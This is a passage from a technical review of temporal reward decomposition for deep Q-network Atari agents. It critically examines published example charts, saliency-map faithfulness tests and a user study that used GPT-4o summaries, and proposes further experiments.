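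Comparing predicted and actual rewards one step at a time exaggerates small timing errors. If the network predicts the full reward at step 6 and it arrives at step 7, this comparison counts a complete miss at each step. Comparing running totals solves this, because the totals differ only at step 6. If the reward never arrived, they would also differ at every later step.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this test on the reward vectors of a deep Q-network. The taxi experiment has the closest design, with exact answers for every step and action, but it doesn't use a neural network. Nagarajan and colleagues use deep networks and real games, and compare predictions with returns over whole evaluation episodes, but only for total Q-values. Kim and colleagues split the Q-value by time using simulation, so they have the rewards needed for the comparison but no learned vector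 to test.

A simpler version, which doesn't need saved games, is to store the agent's reward vector at every step of normal play and later compare it with the rewards that followed. Each step gives only one sample, but an evaluation run contains thousands of steps, and Towers and colleagues already ran such evaluations throughout training. The comparison would show whether the predicted timing is right for the actions the agent takes, but not for the actions it rejects, which action effects also depend on.

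## Examples from Atari games and what they can show

No published test has compared TRD's predictions for single time steps with the rewards that arrive, so the main evidence for its explanations is pictures of individual moments in Atari games. Towers and colleagues made these pictures with agents that predict the next 40 rewards separately (*N* = 40, *w* = 1). Their bar charts show the predicted rewards from t+1, the reward for the present action, to t+40, with the discount removed and the tail element left out.

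### Rewards at regular intervals

In *Space Invaders*, the chart peaks every 8 or 9 steps, and in *Breakout*, about every 15. At the usual four frames per step and 60 frames per second, these intervals are roughly half a second and one second of play. Towers and colleagues point out that a player can only hit aliens or break bricks periodically, so the charts fit what people know about the games.

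The network could predict evenly spaced peaks on almost any ordinary *Breakout* screen without using the layout of the bricks. It would only need to have learned that points come about a second apart and that the next one is due when the ball nears the wall.

Screens where rewards depart from their usual rhythm would show whether a network uses the layout or has only learned that rhythm. In *Breakout*, the ball sometimes slips through a gap and hits several bricks in quick succession from behind the wall. In *Space Invaders*, a shot may be about to pass between two aliens. If the network uses the layout, its peaks should move or disappear on these screens; otherwise they would stay at the usual distance.

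Towers and colleagues also made videos of the charts over whole episodes. Towers later wrote that the predicted rewards move towards the present like waves, and took this as a sign that the agent clearly understands its future rewards. But training tends to produce this movement whether or not the predictions are right. Because of bootstrapping, a false peak should also advance one place per step until it reaches the first entry, the only one trained directly on an observed reward. A viewer can therefore check a prediction at the left edge of the chart, by seeing whether a reward arrives with the peak.

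### Reading an expected reward as confidence

Towers and colleagues interpret the height of a bar as the agent's confidence that it will receive a reward at that step. If the reward can only be 0 or 1, its expected value is indeed a probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=0\cdot P(R=0)+1\cdot P(R=1)=P(R=1)$$

They justify this by saying that Atari rewards are whole numbers and that training clips them to between −1 and 1. That isn't quite enough, because when rewards can be negative, the expected value is $P(R=1)-P(R=-1)$, so gains and penalties can cancel, as in the taxi example. Grouping steps causes a different problem, since an entry covering five steps of *Ms. Pac-Man* may count two pellets. In the conference version, Towers and colleagues say their analysis of confidence is limited to binary rewards and suggest that future work could predict a probability distribution for each reward.

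The charted games don't subtract points, so the formula holds for the true expected rewards. The network's estimates can still fall outside the range of a probability because training doesn't keep them between 0 and 1. Towers later published a *Breakout* prediction of 1.03. A bar of 0.8 is also an estimate, with an error of unknown size.

A bar is better understood as a forecast of how often a reward will come than as "confidence", which also suggests that the bar accounts for gaps in what the network has learned. Training on squared errors pulls a prediction towards the average over all the screens that the network can't tell apart. If it confuses two equally common kinds of screen, one where a shot always hits at step 6 and one where it always misses, both get a bar of 0.5, although neither outcome is uncertain. On a screen unlike any in its training, the network might predict 0.9 with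 no good basis. The calibration test with rollouts could check how accurate these forecasts are.

### One late reward or several unlikely ones

The *Space Invaders* chart has sharp peaks at t+6 and t+15. The third reward is spread over t+23 and t+24, and the fourth over t+30 to t+40. Towers and colleagues infer that the agent is less confident about the exact step of more distant rewards. This is only one possible reading, since several unlikely rewards could produce the same averages.

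Adding up the bars over a stretch of time gives the expected number of rewards in it, not the probability of getting any. Suppose the eleven bars from t+30 to t+40 were all 1/11, so that they added up to 1. Very different futures would produce this chart:

| What could happen from t+30 to t+40 | Chance of at least one reward |
|---|---|
| Exactly one reward, equally likely at each step | 100% |
| An independent 1-in-11 chance at each step | 65% |
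| A reward at every step or at none | 9% |

The chance of at least one reward is no lower than the tallest bar and no higher than the sum of the bars (or 1, if the sum is larger). Knowledge of the game narrows this range. For example, if hits are at least 8 steps apart, at most two can occur in eleven steps, so if the expected number is 1, the chance of at least one hit is 50 per cent or more.

Counting the rewards in individual rollouts would show which future is the right one. Another option is to train the network to predict when the next reward will come. For rewards of 0 or 1, let $f_i$ be the probability that the first reward arrives *i* steps from now. Its training targets are

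$$f_0\leftarrow r,\qquad f_i(s,a)\leftarrow(1-r)\,f_{i-1}(s',a')$$

Only one step can bring the first reward, so the sum of these probabilities up to step *k* is the chance of at least one reward by then. None of the published examples uses such outputs. They would clarify only the next reward, so the fourth reward in *Space Invaders* would need further outputs.

Low bars also need careful interpretation. Towers later published another *Space Invaders* chart with a language model's summary, which describes a peak of 0.8 followed by values of about 0.02 to 0.03. He had told the model that values near zero were noise. But 35 bars of 0.025 add up to almost 0.9 expected rewards, more than the peak. These bars might be noise or one fairly likely hit whose timing the network can't predict. A running total would help distinguish the two, because errors with random signs would mostly cancel while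 a real reward would accumulate.

### Where the spread comes from

The charts differ a lot in how precisely they date a reward:

| Game | Predicted rewards | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| *Space Invaders* | Every 8 or 9 steps | Sharp at t+6 and t+15, two steps at t+23, eleven steps from t+30 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | About every 3 steps | Sharp until t+25, then generally two steps |
| *Breakout*, second example | One, then none for 30 steps | Two steps |
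| *Seaquest* | Centred around t+5 | Very low confidence in any particular step |

Towers and colleagues attribute the uncertainty about distant steps in the *Space Invaders* and *Breakout* charts to randomness in the environment and to the random exploratory actions the agent takes 1 per cent of the time.

Exploratory actions are unlikely to be why the *Seaquest* prediction is vague. With *w* = 1, random moves after the first action don't affect the training target. Even if they did, the chance of a random move within five steps would be only about 5 per cent, and the prediction is already vague five steps ahead. The chance within 25 steps would be 22 per cent, yet the *Ms. Pac-Man* peaks stay sharp that far ahead.

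The Farama Foundation, which maintains the standard software for Atari experiments, describes the games as entirely deterministic. Researchers therefore often add randomness, for instance with sticky actions, which *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) introduced. The versions labelled v0 and v5 use sticky actions, repeating the previous action 25 per cent of the time, and v4 does not.

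Towers and colleagues don't say which version they used, but they took their teachers from a public collection of trained agents. CleanRL, an open-source project that publishes such agents, trained its *Breakout* agent on v4 and uses its published agents as teachers in its QDagger code. If the TRD agents came from a similar set-up, the game itself was deterministic, and an agent that always chose its highest-valued action would get each reward at one exact step.

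Even in a deterministic game, identical inputs to the network can lead to different futures, because four small grey frames don't show everything in the game's memory, such as a hidden timer. The agent's preferred actions also kept changing during training, so the predictions may still blend the reward timings of slightly different policies.

Bootstrapping can also blur the predictions, because errors build up along the chain of estimates behind each distant entry. Suppose that each time a reward moves one place along the vector, the network puts 1 per cent of it one place too early and 1 per cent one place too late. The tallest bar for a guaranteed reward would be 0.89 after 6 moves and 0.56 after 35, with the rest on neighbouring steps. The chart would make distant rewards look less certain even though nothing in the game was uncertain.

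Experiments could help distinguish these causes. Running the game several times from one saved moment would reveal any randomness in the environment. If every run gave the same result, one could look for other moments with nearly identical frames. If the rewards following those moments came at different times, that would suggest hidden information; otherwise, it would suggest errors in the network. Longer training should reduce those errors but can't supply information missing from the frames. Towers and colleagues leave open whether more training would make the agent more confident.

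### The ball and the bricks

Towers and colleagues illustrate temporal feature importance with two Grad-CAM maps of a *Breakout* screen, one for the predicted reward at t+1 and one for the predicted reward at t+40. The ball matters most at t+1, while the bricks matter more at t+40. They consider this sensible because the number and position of the remaining bricks should matter more in the long run than the ball's current position.

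The maps come from the first convolutional layer, which affects what they highlight. In a separate comparison using ordinary Atari agents, Towers found that first-layer maps highlight small details such as the ball, second-layer maps add the bricks, and third-layer maps highlight areas at the edges with no clear meaning. He chose the second layer for another set of maps, partly because the first often missed important features like the bricks. The bricks do appear at t+40, so the first layer can't have missed them entirely here. But it may exaggerate the ball's importance at t+1, so the comparison should be repeated in the other layers.

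Grad-CAM can also highlight the wrong place because it gives each channel a single weight. Imagine a channel that detects horizontal edges at 400 places. The predicted reward depends on the channel only at the paddle, where the gradient is 0.4, so the channel's weight is 0.4/400 = 0.001. If the channel's response is 1 at the paddle and 5 along the wall, the paddle scores 0.001 and the wall 0.005. The map would show the wall as five times as important as the paddle, although changing the channel's response at the wall would not change the prediction.

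The difference between the two maps is even harder to interpret, because normalising each map separately can make a feature look more important when its influence has shrunk. Towers and colleagues don't report the predicted rewards behind the two maps. If the network predicted almost no reward at t+40, the bright bricks would only be influencing a negligible value. By the paper's definitions, t+40 is the last entry before the tail element, so an indexing error of one place would produce a map of the tail element instead. The bricks would naturally matter to that element, which is the predicted sum of all later rewards.

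On a screen from the middle of an episode, the bricks again gain importance at t+40. On a screen from the end, the pattern for the ball is reversed, with high importance at t+40 and little at t+1. Towers and colleagues call this unexpected and say the reason is unclear.

One possible reason is that, with few bricks left, the ball's path may determine whether it hits anything within 40 steps. This explanation is about as plausible as the original one. If people can explain either result after seeing it, neither result is much evidence about whether the maps are right.

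A better test would fix the prediction in advance and use hundreds of screens. It could calculate the ball's share of the total score at each of the 40 steps and plot the average across screens, without normalising the maps separately. The plot should also show the predicted reward at each step and separate screens with many bricks from those with few. Even a clear trend would describe only the maps, so experiments that edit the screen would be needed to test whether the network relies on the ball and the bricks.

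### Firing or waiting in *Seaquest*

In *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine and shoots at enemies. Towers and colleagues chart the predicted rewards for firing and for doing nothing, and the difference between them. The difference spikes once in each direction and then stays close to zero. They conclude that firing brings a reward sooner, and that an agent that waits will probably fire on the next step or soon after and get the same reward slightly later. The caption wrongly lists the actions as left and right, an error Towers later corrected.

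If the spikes come from a delayed shot, they have almost no influence on the agent's choice. They are large but nearly cancel in the Q-value, because a delay of one step reduces the reward's discounted value by only 1 per cent. A small error anywhere in the two vectors could outweigh that difference.

The same chart could also appear if firing now hits one enemy and waiting leads the agent to hit another a little later, since both hits would count as 1 after clipping. A timing error in the network's predictions would again produce a pair of spikes. This may happen if the agent rarely waits in such positions, because the prediction for waiting then relies more on similar screens.

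Towers's later copy of the chart plots the difference as doing nothing minus firing, on a scale marked from −0.75 to 0.5, so the negative spike, for firing, seems to be the larger one. The reward after waiting might be spread over several steps, in which case the differences would still add up to zero. If they don't, waiting lowers the chance of a hit as well as delaying the shot.

Towers and colleagues also say that the choice makes no long-term difference to the expected rewards. The chart supports this only for the next 40 steps. The submarine has a limited oxygen supply, for example, and running short could affect rewards after that. The difference between the tail elements would show whether the network predicts any such effect, and reporting it would require no further calculation.

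The delayed-shot explanation could be tested directly by restoring the game, forcing each action, and recording when the agent next fires and which enemy it hits. If this explanation is right, the agent should hit the same enemy one or two steps later.

### Moving left or right

The other action comparisons are about movement. In *River Raid*, the player flies a plane up a river and shoots at targets. According to Towers and colleagues, the expected reward is 0.8 if the agent moves left and 0.2 if it moves right, and the predictions for the two actions slowly converge afterwards. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, moving left takes the agent towards pellets and moving right takes it away from them. The predicted rewards are much higher for moving left than for moving right, where they reach only about 0.5.

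The obvious explanation for *River Raid* is that moving left lines the plane up with a target, but it might also be that moving right makes the plane likely to hit the river bank. After a crash, the agent would lose a life and earn nothing until play resumed, and its predicted rewards could then recover gradually. An agent that misses one target should lose about one reward, while a crash should lower every prediction after the first gap until the plane is flying again. Rollouts that record the number of lives would distinguish the two explanations.

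There is also some doubt about what the *River Raid* chart shows. In the copy that Towers later published, the caption names left and right, but the titles above the charts name doing nothing and firing. The scale for the difference is marked only from −0.4 to 0.2, so a gap of 0.6 at any one step would hardly fit. The chart may have a labelling error like the one in *Seaquest*, or it may be a different chart. Towers and colleagues have published their code and trained networks, so someone could plot the example again. Until then, it's safer to conclude only that one action can substantially change the near-term predictions.

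### Agreement with human expectations

Towers and colleagues repeatedly support their examples by noting that they match what people would expect. This is weaker evidence if a faulty method would match too, which would happen quite often in these games. The ball and the bricks are the most prominent objects on a *Breakout* screen, so many bad saliency maps would highlight one or the other.

Towers and colleagues don't say how they picked their screens or how many they looked at, which further weakens the support their examples provide. If a faulty method produced a sensible-looking picture for 30 per cent of screens, someone who looked at ten screens would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one. Towers and colleagues do deserve credit for including the reversed *Breakout* map, which a more selective set of examples would have omitted.

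The most serious difficulty is that people want explanations partly to discover when an agent doesn't play as they expect. An agent may have learned a strange rule that happens to score well. A faithful map of that agent should look wrong to a human viewer, and a method that always produced sensible-looking maps would hide the problem. If researchers choose methods by how well the maps match their expectations, they will tend to reject the methods that would reveal such agents.

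### Forming hypotheses and finding bugs

A single example can still suggest a hypothesis worth testing. The reversed *Breakout* map suggests that the ball's importance for distant rewards grows as the bricks disappear, and the *Seaquest* chart suggests that waiting one step delays a hit on the same enemy. Both hypotheses depend on having a prediction for each step.

A single example can also expose an error, because some predictions are impossible under the rules of the game. The expected value of a clipped reward can't exceed 1, and it can't be negative in a game without penalties. The network shouldn't predict a broken brick while the ball is too far away to reach one. These checks don't require knowing how the agent plays, and a program could run them on every screen of an episode.

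Comparing consecutive predictions can find less obvious errors. After each step, one can calculate how far every entry is from its training target:

$$\delta_0=r-q_0(s,a),\qquad \delta_i=\gamma\,q_{i-1}(s',a')-q_i(s,a)\quad\text{for }1\le i\le N-1$$

An ordinary deep Q-network has only one such error per step, which combines all future rewards. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 1 five steps from now, and on the next screen the network predicts it one step too early. The ordinary error is only about 0.01, because the total hardly changes. The separate errors are close to 1 and −1 at two neighbouring entries, and they show when the network changed its prediction and for which future step. A developer could look first at the screens with the largest errors. In a game with real randomness, some of these changes would be justified, since new information should change a forecast.

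Towers and colleagues expect TRD to help researchers and developers debug agents in this way, but none of their examples includes a bug found using TRD.

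## Tests that change the input or the network

If a saliency map is faithful, changing a highlighted region should affect the network's output more than changing an unhighlighted one, and replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers should change the map. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers ran both kinds of test on image classifiers and game-playing agents. The maps for agents explained the whole policy or value estimate, so the results apply only indirectly to TRD's maps of the reward predicted for one future step.

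### Planted hints

Greydanus and colleagues tested their blur method on agents that they had encouraged to rely on a known part of the screen. For each frame, they lit one of a row of pixels at the top of the screen to show which action a strong "expert" agent had picked. They then trained new agents to imitate the expert, which an agent could do by using these hint pixels and ignoring the game. They trained control agents the same way, but gave the hint pixels random values.

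After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level on average, and Greydanus and colleagues couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. But the maps differed clearly in all three games.

The control agents make this result more convincing. Both groups had hint pixels on their screens, so a method that only highlighted bright spots would have produced similar maps for both. But Greydanus and colleagues judged the difference by eye and didn't score the maps. The hints were also easy to detect, since they never moved and one pixel indicated the right action. For the rest of the screen, nobody knows what a correct map would look like. On some frames, the maps for agents with real hints also highlighted the ball, and we can't tell from the experiment whether those agents used the ball or the maps were wrong.

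Researchers could also plant a feature to test maps for single future steps against a known answer. Suppose a modified *Breakout* had a bar in one corner that shrank by one unit per step and gave a bonus point when it disappeared. With 20 units left, removing the bar should lower the prediction for the step when the bonus is due and barely change the others, so only that step's map should highlight the bar. The bar has to stay on the screen until the bonus. If a light flashed 20 steps before the bonus instead, the network couldn't learn by bootstrapping to predict the bonus from the flash, because the screens in between would contain no sign that a bonus was coming.

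### Editing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, first reviewed how researchers used saliency maps for game-playing agents. They found 46 claims based on these maps in 11 papers. In all 46, the researchers took the salient regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only 3 of the claims had any further experimental support.

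They then tested three claims of their own about agents that play *Breakout* and *Amidar*, a maze game similar to *Pac-Man*. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers move objects and then draws the screen as usual.

In *Breakout*, a tunnel through the bricks was highly salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay salient when the whole wall shifts sideways. Its saliency fell when the wall moved left and rose when it moved right. Mirroring the ball, paddle and bricks together also changed the saliency pattern. Atrey and colleagues concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location. This is evidence against the agent having learned a general rule of aiming at tunnels, but the saliency maps may still be accurate. An agent that always digs on the same side may have learned to use tunnels only there,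 and a faithful map would then change when the tunnel moved.

In *Amidar*, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's rewards to varying degrees, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency changed over time in almost the same way as before. The correlation between the changes in reward and saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency doesn't determine behaviour.

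The agent's loss of reward when the displayed score is falsified is also evidence in favour of the saliency maps. The displayed score has no effect on the game, so falsifying it could harm the agent only if the network was using it. A saliency map measures how sensitive the output is to a region, so it may look the same whether the score is true or false.

The result for *Amidar*'s enemies is more damaging, because a pattern that had seemed obvious in the maps was mostly absent. Atrey and colleagues had noticed that enemies seemed to become more salient as they came closer. Over 1,000 frames, only one of the five enemies showed a clear correlation in that direction (−0.28), and another showed a weaker one in the opposite direction. (A correlation printed as −0.298 is probably a misprint for −0.0298, which would match its p-value.) When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, all five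 correlations were close to zero, between −0.063 and 0.039.

Huber, Limmer and André (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that this approach has a weakness, since a claim may fail either because the map was wrong or because people misread a correct map.

### Randomising the weights

Randomising a network's weights tests a method without anyone having to interpret its maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) argues that the weights contain what a network has learned, so an explanation of it should depend on them. For the linear function $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so new weights give new scores. The paper randomises real networks in two ways. The cascading version starts at the output layer and works backwards until every layer is random, while the independent version randomises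 only one layer.

According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps did not depend on the weights. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, so its failure doesn't show that plain Grad-CAM, the method in TRD's published examples, has the same fault.

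Adebayo and colleagues also trained classifiers on shuffled labels and checked whether the maps changed. For a TRD agent, one could shuffle the rewards among the stored transitions before training. The network could then learn little more than the average reward, so any tendency for the ball to matter early and the bricks to matter late should disappear.

The outcome of a randomisation test also depends on the images. If an image contains one object on a blank background, almost any method will highlight the object, whatever the network has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore uses images with several objects and trains different networks on them, one to recognise a digit and another to recognise a shape. On these images, plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed the test.

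*Breakout* screens are mostly black, so they have the same problem. Maps for a trained network and a random one might both highlight the ball, paddle and bricks because there is little else to highlight. Comparing a TRD network's outputs with each other is more informative, since they predict different things from the same screen.

Failing the test discredits a method, but passing it shows only that the method's maps depend on the weights. A method that converted the weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass, because it would give a different map for every set of weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to an image classifier and finds that randomising the weights greatly changes the maps. It takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, which goes further than the result supports.

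### A benchmark on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues trained deep Q-networks on *Breakout*, *Space Invaders*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Frostbite*, and compared five perturbation methods on 1,000 screens from each game. Two were SARFA and the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues. The others were:

- occlusion, which covers one small square at a time with a plain colour and measures the drop in the chosen action's Q-value
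- RISE, which covers many random parts of the screen and averages the results
- LIME, which divides the screen into patches and fits a simple model that predicts the output from the patches left visible

Most of the methods passed the cascading randomisation test. The main exception was the blur method, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomised, even though that layer has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. Huber and colleagues tried two modifications to find the cause. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference. Measuring the change in the chosen action's Q-value, instead of the squared change in all the Q-values, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

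A short calculation suggests why. Let Δ*h* be the change that blurring a region causes in the last hidden layer, and let *W* be the weights leading from there to *m* outputs. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², the average score of the region is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2\right]=\frac{m\sigma^2}{2}\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$$

So a random output layer tends to produce a map of how much each region disturbs the hidden layer. The trained network's map can easily look similar, because it too adds up squared changes over many outputs. The more outputs there are, the closer a random layer's map comes to the average over random weights. With *m* outputs and normally distributed weights, it typically deviates by √(2/*m*) of that average, which is 71 per cent for 4 outputs and 5 per cent for the 738 outputs of a TRD network with 18 actions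 and *N* = 40. Adding up squared changes over all the reward vectors would therefore make the blur method's fault worse, while a separate map for each entry avoids it.

Huber and colleagues also tested whether the most salient pixels affect the network's output most. They started with a screen of solid black or random noise and uncovered the real pixels 84 at a time (1.2 per cent of the screen), from most to least salient. If a map is right, the output should rise quickly, so they scored each map by the area under the output curve. They did this for the Q-value of the chosen action and for its advantage, the amount by which that Q-value exceeds the average across all actions.

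The scores depended heavily on how the method and the test hid the pixels. These are the average Q-value scores for *Ms. Pac-Man*:

| Map | Test starting from black | Test starting from noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Changing the colour of the squares reversed the result, and each version did worse than a random map on one of the tests. In *Breakout*, LIME did best on most measures, but the scores varied widely between screens. Its highest average was 7.48, with a standard deviation of 9.6.

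The best method also depended on the output. Occlusion was generally better at finding pixels that affect the Q-value, and SARFA was better for the advantage. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, every method except SARFA often highlighted the displayed score. Huber and colleagues consider this reasonable, because the score helps to estimate future reward but isn't needed to choose a move.

*Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions!* (Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan, 2026) reports problems with the faithfulness of causal explanations of reinforcement learning agents, so doubts about faithfulness extend beyond saliency maps.

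### Screens unlike any the agent has seen

The main objection to perturbation is that an edited screen may be unlike any screen the network was trained on, so the network's output for it may reveal little about how it handles real screens. Atrey and colleagues say such edits aren't "naturalistic", because the game itself could not have produced the edited screen.

The benchmark by Huber and colleagues contains evidence for this objection. In the test that starts from noise, all but one of the average Q-value scores for *Breakout* and *Space Invaders* were negative. The exception was 0.07, for occlusion with grey squares in *Space Invaders*. Neither game subtracts points, so no real screen can have a negative Q-value. Some agents gave a completely hidden screen a higher value than the original. The test therefore partly measures how the network reacts to noise.

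One reply is to edit the screen more gently. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring over grey squares because blurring a ball mainly makes its position uncertain. But blurring isn't neutral either, since in the benchmark the blurred versions also did better when the test started from noise than from black.

Huber and colleagues suggest asking which objects' presence matters, which is more specific than asking what is "important". Covering objects with black produces a map of this in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the background is black and covering an object amounts to deleting it.

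Atrey and colleagues instead edit the state of the game and let the game draw the screen. The screen is then always drawn properly, but it may show something the agent has never seen, such as a tunnel on the right-hand side. An edit can also unintentionally change something else that matters, which they call a "fat-hand" intervention.

Removing bricks in *Breakout* is a fairly natural edit, because gaps appear in the wall in every game. Removing the ball is riskier because the ball is also missing before each serve, so the network may respond as if the player had just lost a life and predict a long wait for the next reward. Moving the ball to another place on a plausible path would avoid this.

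### Layers and other settings

Maps can also change because of settings that have nothing to do with the agent. In an appendix to his thesis, Towers compares Grad-CAM and the blur method on *Breakout*, *Space Invaders* and *Seaquest*, using a deep Q-network and Rainbow, a later version with several improvements. The two methods gave very different maps for the same network. This doesn't prove that either is wrong, because they measure different things, but a reader who saw only one map could reach a different explanation from a reader who saw only the other.

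Towers chose the second convolutional layer for Grad-CAM partly because its larger highlighted areas were easier to see over the game image. This was sensible for a user survey, but being easier to see doesn't make a map more faithful.

For the blur method, he tried spacing the blurred places 2, 4, 5 and 8 pixels apart. At a spacing of 2, the method picked out the smallest features, and at 8 only the larger ones. He saw no important difference overall and kept the recommended 5. The shape of the blur helps to explain why the method picked out only larger features at a spacing of 8. With the mask that Greydanus and colleagues used, a point midway between four neighbouring centres gets 78 per cent of the full blur at a spacing of 5 but only 53 per cent at 8, so a small ball there would seem less important.

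Towers made these comparisons by eye. Huber and colleagues warn that adjusting settings until the maps look reasonable can produce maps that are convincing but wrong. They ranked 4,918 combinations of settings by a score that combined their tests. For occlusion with black squares, the score fell from 6.76 with squares one pixel wide to 2.33 at two pixels and −0.06 at four. Their tests uncover individual pixels, so the ranking probably favours very fine maps.

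### A test of maps for single future steps

In the published *Breakout* maps, the ball matters most for the reward at t+1 and the bricks matter more at t+40. An experiment could check whether the network's predictions really depend on them in this way:

1. Choose several hundred screens at random from recorded games before looking at any maps. Include early and late stages of the game, with the ball both near the wall and far from it.
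2. Edit the state of the game to create versions with the ball moved, the ball removed, or a group of bricks removed. All four frames of the input must show the edit.
3. Record the change in every entry of the reward vector, including the tail element, for the action that the agent originally preferred. For an edit to feature *f*, this is $\Delta_i^f=q_i(s,a)-q_i(s_f,a)$, where $s_f$ is the edited state.
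4. For each future step, rank the features by the size of these changes and by their total score on that step's map, then calculate the correlation between the rankings. For Grad-CAM, use the scores before the cut-off at zero.
5. Replace the output weights with random numbers of similar size and make the maps again. These maps should no longer agree with the changes measured in the original network.

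With 500 screens and 20 edits each, the third step takes about 10,000 passes through the network and no retraining. The edited games remain playable, so a researcher could let the agent keep playing and see whether the real rewards change as predicted.

Random output weights can also show whether the contrast between the two published maps is unusual. Every entry of the reward vector uses the same hidden layers, so the maps for t+1 and t+40 differ only because their output weights differ. One could draw 1,000 pairs of random weight vectors, make a map for each vector, and count how many pairs show an equally strong shift from ball to bricks. If many do, the published contrast is weak evidence that the network has learned anything about time.

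The test should treat the brick the ball is about to hit separately from the rest of the wall. Removing that brick should delay the next reward, so the brick should matter as much as the ball for a near step. A map for that step that highlights only the ball would be suspicious.

There is also good reason to doubt that the ball matters only early. The agent in the published example predicts a reward about every 15 steps. Moving the ball three steps back along its path should delay the next hit by three steps, and probably the later ones too. If the network predicts the timing of distant hits precisely, the ball's position will affect those predictions. If it spreads them over many steps, moving the ball will change each entry only slightly, and the ball will seem unimportant only because the predicted timing is imprecise. Adding up the entries in blocks of ten before comparing them would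 help separate changes in the number of rewards from changes in their timing.

The size of the edits matters too, because removing 50 bricks will usually have a larger effect than removing 5. The fairest comparison is therefore how the relative effect of the same two edits changes over time:

$$R_i=\frac{\text{average of }|\Delta_i^{\text{bricks}}|}{\text{average of }|\Delta_i^{\text{ball}}|}$$

The discount cancels in this ratio. Here are two possible results, with invented numbers:

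| | Ball, t+1 to t+5 | Bricks, t+1 to t+5 | Ratio | Ball, t+36 to t+40 | Bricks, t+36 to t+40 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| Refutes the claim | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

If the ratio is no higher for the late steps than for the early ones, and there are enough screens to rule out chance, the claim is false for this network, even if the maps look sensible. If the ratio rises but the maps rank the features differently than the edits do, the claim is right and the maps are unreliable evidence for it.

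## Studies of whether people understand the agent better

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could interpret TRD's explanations. (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning.) They showed participants an agent's predicted rewards and asked what the agent was trying to achieve. Participants were right about 35 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Studies of explanations that split the Q-value by reward type had more encouraging results.

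### Turning reward vectors into text

A chart of 40 predicted rewards is hard to read for anyone who doesn't know what an expected reward is. In his thesis, Towers tried to solve this by having GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, summarise the numbers in one sentence. He compared prompts with three levels of background knowledge:

1. The basic prompt describes the numbers only as predicted rewards. It has instructions to report when the rewards come, whether they are positive or negative, and whether they form a regular pattern.
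2. The second prompt adds what earns a reward in the game, and that an expected reward can be read as a probability.
3. The third prompt adds the current screen.

Towers rounded the rewards to two decimal places and included two worked examples. In one, the fifth number is 4 and the rest are zero, and the correct summary is that the agent expects a reward of 4 in five time steps.

He tried the prompts on six screens from *Breakout*, *Space Invaders* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. He judged the summaries effective, although adding the screen made little difference, perhaps because GPT-4o had little training on Atari images. He didn't measure their accuracy, and several of the published examples contain mistakes. In one *Breakout* chart the tallest bar is only 0.27, but according to the summaries from both prompts with knowledge of the game, the agent was highly confident of breaking a brick. In a *Space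 Invaders* example, the summaries from the three prompts place the same peak two, three and one steps ahead. For one *Ms. Pac-Man* chart, the summary from the basic prompt has peaks every 6 or 7 steps, while the one from the second prompt lists nine dots, on average 4 steps apart.

Newer language models may make fewer of these mistakes, and a short program could report the number, sign and spacing of the predicted rewards without making any. Towers chose a language model because it adapts to a new game more easily than fixed sentence templates.

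### Four agents with different goals

To test the summaries, Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man* for different rewards:

| Goal | Reward | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | 1 for each dot | Every 2 or 3 steps |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | 1 for each pill or blue ghost | Every 20 to 30 steps |
| Survive | 0.5 for each step alive | Every step |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each step alive | Every step until the agent dies |

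Participants saw a screen from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and picked that agent's goal from the four. There were four kinds of explanation:

- a video of what the agent did after a similar screen in its past play
- a chart of the next 40 predicted rewards from TRD, with a language model's summary
- a sentence stating the agent's next action
- a SARFA saliency map for the agent's next action

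The researchers recruited 100 people from North America and the UK through Prolific, a crowdsourcing website. Each participant answered four questions for each of the four kinds of explanation, in random order and without feedback. The median time for the survey was about 14 minutes. The 20 screens, four agents and four kinds of explanation made 320 different questions, and each received five answers.

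In the published accounts, Towers and colleagues don't explain how they obtained the reward vectors for the reward summaries or whether they checked them. They describe the agents as standard deep Q-networks, which don't output reward vectors. They also don't specify which prompt they used. The published *Ms. Pac-Man* prompt with knowledge of the game describes every reward as coming from eating something, which is wrong for two of the four agents. If they used that prompt, GPT-4o might have described the surviving agent's steady 0.5 as a moderate chance of eating a dot at every step.

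### The reward summary's lead comes from one goal

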